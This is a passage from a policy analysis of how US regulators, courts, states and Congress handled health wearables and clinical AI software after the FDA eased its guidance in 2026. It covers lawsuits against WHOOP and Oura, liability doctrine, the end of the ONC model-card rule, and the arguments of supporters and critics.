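The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with dangerous consumer goods. In 2022, for example, it announced that Fitbit was recalling about a million Ionic smartwatches sold in the United States because their batteries could overheat and burn people.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has authority over "consumer products", but the FDA explains in a footnote to its wellness guidance that this generally excludes products that are legally medical devices. The FDA doesn't intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices, so the boundary between the two agencies is unsettled for many wearables. The FDA says it may consult the CPSC about particular products, and that both agencies may have authority over some devices under other statutes.

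A maker could try to use this uncertainty by telling the CPSC that its wristband is a device. That would be a strange defense, since the company would be admitting that it sells a device without authorization. The larger problem is that a wrong reading doesn't directly cause a physical injury such as a burn, and it isn't clear that the commission would treat it as a safety defect.

### *Rowe v. Whoop* and other private suits

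Wendell Rowe sued WHOOP in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 November 2025. In *Rowe v. Whoop, Inc* (2025), he says he chose the top membership, which cost $120 a year more than the middle tier, only because he believed it would give him daily medical-grade blood pressure readings. He alleges that he overpaid, not that a wrong reading injured him.

The complaint argues that WHOOP deceptively advertised the feature as medical-grade. It also argues that the product was illegal to sell, and therefore worthless, because the FDA's warning letter had called the feature adulterated and misbranded. Private citizens can't sue to enforce the federal device law, so Rowe relies on a California statute that also bans the sale of misbranded devices.

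The plaintiff is suing under three California consumer protection laws and for unjust enrichment. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Whoop There It Is*, he wants damages, restitution and an injunction, and hopes to represent other buyers.

The FDA has since closed its case against WHOOP, which makes the second argument harder to make. But the closeout letter covers only the modified version of the feature, and Rowe bought the original version.

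The deception argument doesn't depend on the FDA, but parts of it are weak. Rowe saw a box advertising a "Medical-grade Heart Screener with ECG", which describes the heart-rhythm feature that the FDA had cleared. His better evidence is the website, which advertised "medical-grade" insights from a membership that included the blood pressure feature.

No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026, and *Whoop Lawsuit Claims Blood Pressure Monitors Are Falsely Advertised as ‘Medical-Grade’* still describes the case as a proposed class action. Class status matters because few people would hire a lawyer over a $120 price difference.

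A newer suit, a proposed class action filed on 20 August 2026, attacks accuracy more directly. It challenges the smart-ring maker Oura's claim that its sleep tracking is 95% accurate. *Oura sued over its 95% sleep accuracy claim* (Popa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs call the ring's sleep stages AI guesses.

Recent settlements have been about billing and data sharing rather than sensor accuracy. WHOOP agreed in November 2026 to put $11 million into a fund for California members over automatic renewals, subject to court approval, according to the blogger tfk's *WHOOP agrees $11m member payback* (2026). A suit over a menstrual app that shared data with Google settled for $59.5 million, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Claims about billing and data sharing are probably easier to prove than claims about an inaccurate sensor, which require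 expert testing.

### Who is liable when clinical software is wrong

If a doctor follows bad advice from software, the most obvious person for the patient to sue is the doctor. Xu writes that in the apixaban example, where an invented guideline led to an overdose, the physician bears primary malpractice liability under current doctrine for failing to check the citation.

The learned intermediary doctrine, which US courts developed for prescription drugs, gives the software's maker some protection. Under the doctrine, a manufacturer must warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor can judge how the risks apply to that patient. Xu argues that the doctrine makes little sense for a language model that invents its evidence, since the developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect the fault.

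The patient may also struggle to sue the maker under product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. Many states haven't clearly decided whether software is a "product". The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settled this there by covering software, including AI systems. A claim becomes more complicated if a hospital added its own prompts or documents to an assistant, because those changes may have caused the error.

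US law is still developing. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a medical device case, the California Supreme Court kept the learned intermediary doctrine but made it easier for patients to win. A patient no longer has to show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision. It can be enough to show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment.

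Decision-support software stays outside device law partly because a doctor can review the basis for its advice, which is the FDA's fourth criterion. This adds to the doctor's burden, because if the advice is wrong, the maker can use the same fact to argue that she should have caught the error. That argument is fair only if the software made the error easy to catch in the time she had.

Xu proposes that developers carry more of the liability as human review becomes less meaningful. In one of his hypothetical cases, a chatbot screens for suicide risk under the nominal supervision of clinicians, who accept 99% of its "low-risk" results. He would consider treating that chatbot as nearly autonomous. His proposal would give companies a reason to check whether clinicians really review the output, but courts would need good records of how people used the software.

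### The federal transparency rule that is about to end

Hospitals have had one federal source of information, independent of the FDA, about their predictive software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Certified systems support care delivered by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

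A rule from ONC (2024) added transparency requirements for predictive tools in these systems, such as sepsis alerts. From January 2025, developers had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes these attributes, which include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

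In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these "AI model card" requirements. The same proposal would have eliminated 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's AI policy.

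Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule, announced on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still eliminates the model cards. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of it takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December, and the rest on 1 January 2027. The model card requirements were therefore still in force in early December but were due to end within weeks.

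A hospital committee choosing a sepsis alert could use the cards, especially for a tool the FDA had never reviewed, even if ONC is right that few doctors read them. Some of the information may still be available, because the FDA recommends similar disclosures to companies that want their software to meet the fourth criterion. Makers of sepsis alarms have less incentive to follow that recommendation, because the FDA considers their products devices no matter how much they disclose.

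### State laws and hospitals' own checks

States can act under ordinary consumer law. Utah, for example, sued Hims & Hers under the state's Consumer Sales Practices Act, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026).

Some states have also passed laws about AI in health care. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bans companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. An AI therapist could win FDA authorization and still be illegal to offer there. A company that calls its chatbot a wellness coach could argue that the law doesn't apply, so the wording of its claims would matter in Illinois as well as at the FDA.

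Under California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, hospitals and clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their care must disclose this and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed the message. Patients can learn from the disclosure that AI generated the message, but not whether the message is correct.

Hospitals are in a better position to check accuracy because they have the patient records. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to do these local evaluations. A small hospital with little money may therefore depend most on the vendor's information, which it will soon have less right to see.

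### Evidence before sale and reports of harm

None of these constraints requires a company to show an outside party that its product is accurate before selling it. The FTC's rule comes closest, since a company must have evidence for a claim before advertising it. But the rule covers only what the company claims, and the FTC usually asks for the evidence after the product is on sale.

There is also no general duty to report to a central body when a wrong reading or bad advice causes harm. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to tell the CPSC about defects that could create a substantial hazard. This clearly covers a battery that burns people, but may not cover a falsely normal blood pressure reading. If the wristband is legally a device, the CPSC duty generally doesn't apply, and the FDA has chosen not to enforce its own reporting duty.

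Patients and doctors can still voluntarily report problems to the FDA, and Xu notes that the agency's database contains a growing number of reports involving AI decision support. But someone has to suspect the product first, and the man who had the stroke may never suspect his wristband.

### Whether liability after the fact is enough

Supporters of the change reply that the threat of lawsuits and FTC orders gives makers of low-risk products enough reason to be careful. Reviewing every sleep app in advance, they argue, would be expensive and prevent little harm. Makers of unreviewed products also lack the protection from many state-law claims that premarket approval has given makers of high-risk devices since the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

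Karow adds that some unintended use of wellness products is probably acceptable. She asks what harm there is in a person with hypertension getting an idea of his blood pressure, since he would probably seek proper testing if he saw warning signs. Her reasoning works when the device reads too high but not when it reads too low, because he then sees no warning signs.

Liability is probably enough for step counts and sleep scores, since mistakes rarely do much damage, but it is a weaker safeguard for blood pressure and glucose readings. Aura's case suggests that a small company can sell an inaccurate product, lose to the FTC and be unable to pay. Even against a rich company, the man with the stroke would need to show that the wristband misread his blood pressure, that he relied on it, and that he would otherwise have received treatment that prevented the stroke. Cuff readings from the same days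 might prove the wristband was wrong, but he probably stopped taking them because it showed normal blood pressure.

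## Who welcomed the changes and who objected

Companies that make wearables and clinical software mostly welcomed the January guidances. Most objections came from doctors and safety researchers. Many lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules thought the headlines overstated the change.

### Why supporters wanted looser rules

One well-supported complaint was that the old rules left companies unsure which products the FDA would regulate. Apple, Garmin and Google have long sold watches with heart rate monitors that the agency doesn't regulate. But a company could end up worse off for asking about a seemingly similar product. Gonzalez and Newberger write that when smaller, more cautious companies asked, the FDA told them they were making medical devices because the products measured something physiological.

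Makary made much the same criticism at CES. He said the FDA had allowed some measurements in wellness products but not others, which "didn't always make a lot of sense from the outside", according to MedTech Dive's *FDA exempts more wearable, AI features from oversight*.

Rene Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association told Fierce Healthcare that the new guidance draws a significantly clearer line between wellness and medicine, and that he expects "a slew of innovative tools" within two years. In testimony to Congress in April, Quashie (2026) added that people now expect richer information from products they already wear. The guidance settles whether a blood pressure reading by itself makes a wristband a medical device, but it is much less clear about how a company can present that reading.

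Tom Hale, chief executive of the smart-ring maker Oura, welcomed the January changes, but the FDA did not create the new category he had proposed. In a December 2025 op-ed, he called for a category between wellness products and medical devices for "digital health screeners" that warn of a possible problem without diagnosing it, according to AppleInsider's *Oura's FDA lobbying benefits Apple Watch if everyone's smart about the risks*. Oura's app can suggest a visit to a doctor, but it can't name the condition without risking its wellness status.

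A lighter review for such warnings might be a good compromise. No review would be riskier. Apple's cleared hypertension feature misses more than half of cases, and buyers of an unreviewed product might never learn how many it misses.

Keeping a product off the market also has downsides that regulators rarely see. Slingshot AI withdrew its mental health chatbot, Ash, from the United Kingdom over regulatory concerns, then surveyed some of the users who had lost access. Aguilar (2026) reports in *FDA's evolving view of what makes a 'breakthrough' device* that 27% had turned to a general-purpose chatbot and 26% had not sought any support. The result is plausible, though the company has an obvious interest in it.

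The financial argument is weaker. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in health spending. That estimate assumes widespread adoption of AI throughout health care, so it doesn't measure how much these two guidances could save. The magazine's example of a current benefit is WHOOP's partnership with Ferrari, which isn't evidence of improved health.

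Some doctors support the wellness policy too. In MDLinx's *Why the FDA's new digital health guidance has physicians on edge*, oncologist Jorge Nieva calls these products "largely harmless" and says he thinks FDA oversight would mostly add costs, since people can still sue over any harm. In Craven's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* (2026), Gregory Curfman, executive editor of JAMA, argues that regulators should save strict rules for cases that clearly need them. He adds that low-risk wellness software is not a device under current law, so the FDA can't regulate it. He is right about software unrelated to disease, but that exclusion doesn't cover the sensor in a wristband, and estimating blood pressure requires both the sensor and the software.

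Besides its legal argument, the Senate HELP Committee makes a practical one about clinical software. Hospitals build many of these tools themselves from their own data, and the developers and users have historically not dealt with the FDA. Making them submit their tools for review and pay user fees would probably slow them down. But if so many developers never dealt with the agency, the 2022 guidance can't have held them back much; it mainly burdened the companies that tried to follow it.

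### What critics fear

Published objections to the guidances themselves are fairly few. Most come from individual doctors and academics, and no consumer group or former FDA official seems to have published a detailed critique. The American Medical Association, the largest critic, has focused on chatbots and on wellness technology in general.

The most convincing objection is that readings that look medical will be used in medical care, whatever the maker intends. Bair and Djulbegovic (2026) accept in *Easing AI and Wearables Regulation Is a Risky Move* that a step counter needs less scrutiny than a diagnostic test. But as resident physicians they see patients bring consumer readings to appointments, and they note that health systems increasingly import such data into medical records. A blood pressure estimate sold for wellness can therefore influence treatment. The FDA seems to expect some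 use of this kind, since it lets devices in its TEMPO pilot rely on unregulated wearables.

ECRI, a patient-safety organization, similarly warned Congress that wellness devices may look clinically equivalent to regulated ones. In Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Sharona Hoffman offers warning about "wellness" wearables* (2026), law professor Sharona Hoffman adds that constant monitoring can make people anxious and that federal health privacy law leaves much of the data unprotected.

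John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, compares wellness technology to dietary supplements. Since 1994, US law has let supplement makers claim that a pill improves memory, for example, without proving it to the standard for drugs, as long as they add a disclaimer. Whyte points out that buyers may still assume someone has tested the claim, Henry reports in *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*. Whyte doesn't want every sleep app to go through device review. He suggests standards that get stricter the more a product influences health decisions, including independent testing and labels that show whether the evidence comes from clinical trials or just from customers' experience.

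In letters to lawmakers in April, Whyte also argued that a product's function should help determine whether the FDA regulates it, and that a disclaimer shouldn't be enough to exempt a chatbot from review. Aguilar (2026), in *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI*, calls this the letters' most provocative request. It resembles the FDA's old argument against WHOOP and, like that argument, covers too much. Whyte's graduated standards are a better idea. They would let a company sell its wristband without clearance but require it to show how accurate the readings are.

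Bair and Djulbegovic also criticize the policy on single recommendations, calling such a recommendation "a directive dressed up as advice". They give no evidence that one recommendation misleads doctors more than a ranked list would. Their concern about generative AI is more convincing, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer harder to catch.

Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, worry about AI that works alone and refers only difficult cases to a doctor. Patients' safety then depends on the software identifying those cases. They argue that AI is much worse at identifying when it needs a doctor's help than at passing medical exams. One of their examples is a Utah pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions autonomously. The concern is serious, but the January guidance isn't the cause, because the decision-support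 exclusion covers only software that advises clinicians.

Goodman and Morgan's point about handovers applies more directly to a chatbot that takes a patient's history and passes a summary to the doctor. Leaving out a detail could hide a disease, while including every possible diagnosis could lead to needless tests. Researchers could study how much to include, but they would need data that companies can refuse to share.

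Some of the gaps critics describe existed before the January guidances. *Mobile applications for atrial fibrillation self-management*, a review of apps for people with an irregular heart rhythm, found that most of the functions it evaluated fell outside active device regulation. It concludes that many such apps will "continue to reach patients" without anyone checking their clinical accuracy before release.

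Critics are right that the FDA put little in place of the oversight it gave up. GAO suggests a public database of wearables that have passed an independent certification, but warns that a second system beside the FDA's could confuse people and that the cost could favor large manufacturers. Bair and Djulbegovic make a simpler proposal for products the FDA does not oversee, with public summaries of what each product does and how its maker tested it, and reporting of problems after sale. The summaries would cost makers of blood pressure wearables little, because they are already supposed to have validation data.

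### How much the two guidances changed

Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* calls Makary's account of the wellness policy clear and easy to follow, but says it "is not what the new language says". The firm thinks companies still have to avoid suggesting that a product diagnoses or treats disease, and that otherwise "not much has changed". Cooley writes that the decision-support guidance isn't "a sea change", and Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, call its revisions "course corrections". But Sheppard Mullin sees "a significant shift" in the week's announcements as a whole.

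Judging the two documents separately resolves much of this disagreement. Several people who spoke to Fierce Healthcare thought the wellness revision was the bigger change, and the texts support that view.

On 6 January, the FDA reversed its published position that any wristband estimating blood pressure was a medical device, and such wristbands could now qualify as wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger call this a "pendulum swing". Blank Rome is right that the rules on disease claims barely changed, but it understates how much this reversal matters to companies. Makary conveyed the size of the wellness change better than the more cautious lawyers did, but he was wrong to say that avoiding "medical grade" claims was the only condition for qualifying.

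The lawyers' account of the decision-support changes is better. The four criteria still apply, and the FDA still oversees software that analyzes scans or raises urgent alarms. Companies did gain freedom to offer some single recommendations and risk scores, but "simply providing information" was never enough to exempt software from regulation. Some examples are stricter on paper because urgent software now fails two criteria instead of one, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that failing one already made it a device.

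The wellness guidance may also be stricter for a few existing products, such as some watches that alert wearers when their heart rate crosses a set threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger think the new text makes the regulatory position of heart rate monitors more secure, but the FDA now bars wellness notifications from using clinical thresholds. A company whose alert uses the same threshold as doctors could have less protection than it thought.

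Blank Rome also asks whether the Cures Act excludes a blood pressure app from the definition of a device or the app is only under enforcement discretion. The FDA hasn't answered. If the app is excluded, the agency can't investigate whether the maker validated its readings, but it keeps that power under enforcement discretion. The exclusion doesn't cover hardware such as the sensor, so the FDA would probably have some authority either way, though a dispute could be awkward if the fault lay in the software.

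### Products, letters and investment since January

The clearest early effect was Samsung's launch of blood pressure monitoring on its Galaxy Watch in the United States. Android Authority (2026) reports that the feature needs calibration with a cuff and works on the Galaxy Watch 4 and later models. Samsung released the Watch 4 in 2021, so the hardware was ready long before the FDA changed its policy. This supports the claim that the old rules delayed products, but it doesn't show that the delay harmed anyone.

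Samsung told Aguilar it had validated the feature against cuffs in clinical studies, as part of getting regulatory clearance in South Korea and the European Union. American buyers therefore get a product that foreign regulators have examined, although the FDA's wellness policy doesn't require such a review.

Samsung's watch could lose its wellness status if the FDA strictly applies the guidance's ban on naming diseases, though the agency has given no public sign of objecting. In its launch announcement, Samsung says that nearly half of US adults have high blood pressure and that it can lead to heart disease and stroke. The company then promotes the watch as a way to measure and track blood pressure, while stating that the feature isn't intended to prevent or diagnose hypertension.

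Aktiia's Hilo Core followed in July, and in January Oura was working on its own blood pressure feature. The effect on clinical software is harder to see, because a company that relies on the FDA's leniency doesn't have to tell anyone. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free service that searches medical evidence and summarizes patient records, but there is no evidence that the January guidance prompted it.

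*FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA closed its warning letter to WHOOP. This seems to be the only warning letter that the agency has dropped because of the new policy. By early December, no new letter enforcing the wellness conditions against a blood pressure wearable had come to light. Companies may be complying, or the FDA may not be looking. The agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence has lost many top leaders under the Trump administration, according to Aguilar, although its new director, Rick Abramson, said in spring that he was recruiting.

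There is no reliable figure for the investment Makary predicted. GAO cites a market forecast that sales of wearables will grow from almost $87 billion in 2025 to nearly $240 billion by 2032, but the forecast includes industrial products and doesn't isolate the effect of FDA policy. Aguilar reported in April that Avo and Almanac Health, which both make AI tools for clinicians, had each raised $10 million, but investors were already funding such companies before January, so these deals may not have resulted from the FDA's changes.

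### Competing requests to Congress

Industry and the AMA both want Congress to clarify the boundary between wellness products and medical devices, but they want it moved in opposite directions. Quashie supports Representative Balderson's draft House bill, the *Digital Health Screeners Act*, because it would write the FDA's January approach into law. The bill's title uses the same phrase as Hale's op-ed, which suggests that Oura's campaign had some influence.

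The American Medical Association wants lawmakers to make the FDA explain which AI tools count as wellness products and which need review, according to Healthcare Dive. The association also wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without appropriate regulatory review. That would go well beyond reversing the January changes, since the two guidances did not authorize chatbots to treat patients.

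Neither proposal had become law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so Cassidy, a Republican, will no longer chair the Senate health committee. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends, and supporters of Balderson's draft will have to start again in a House his party no longer controls.
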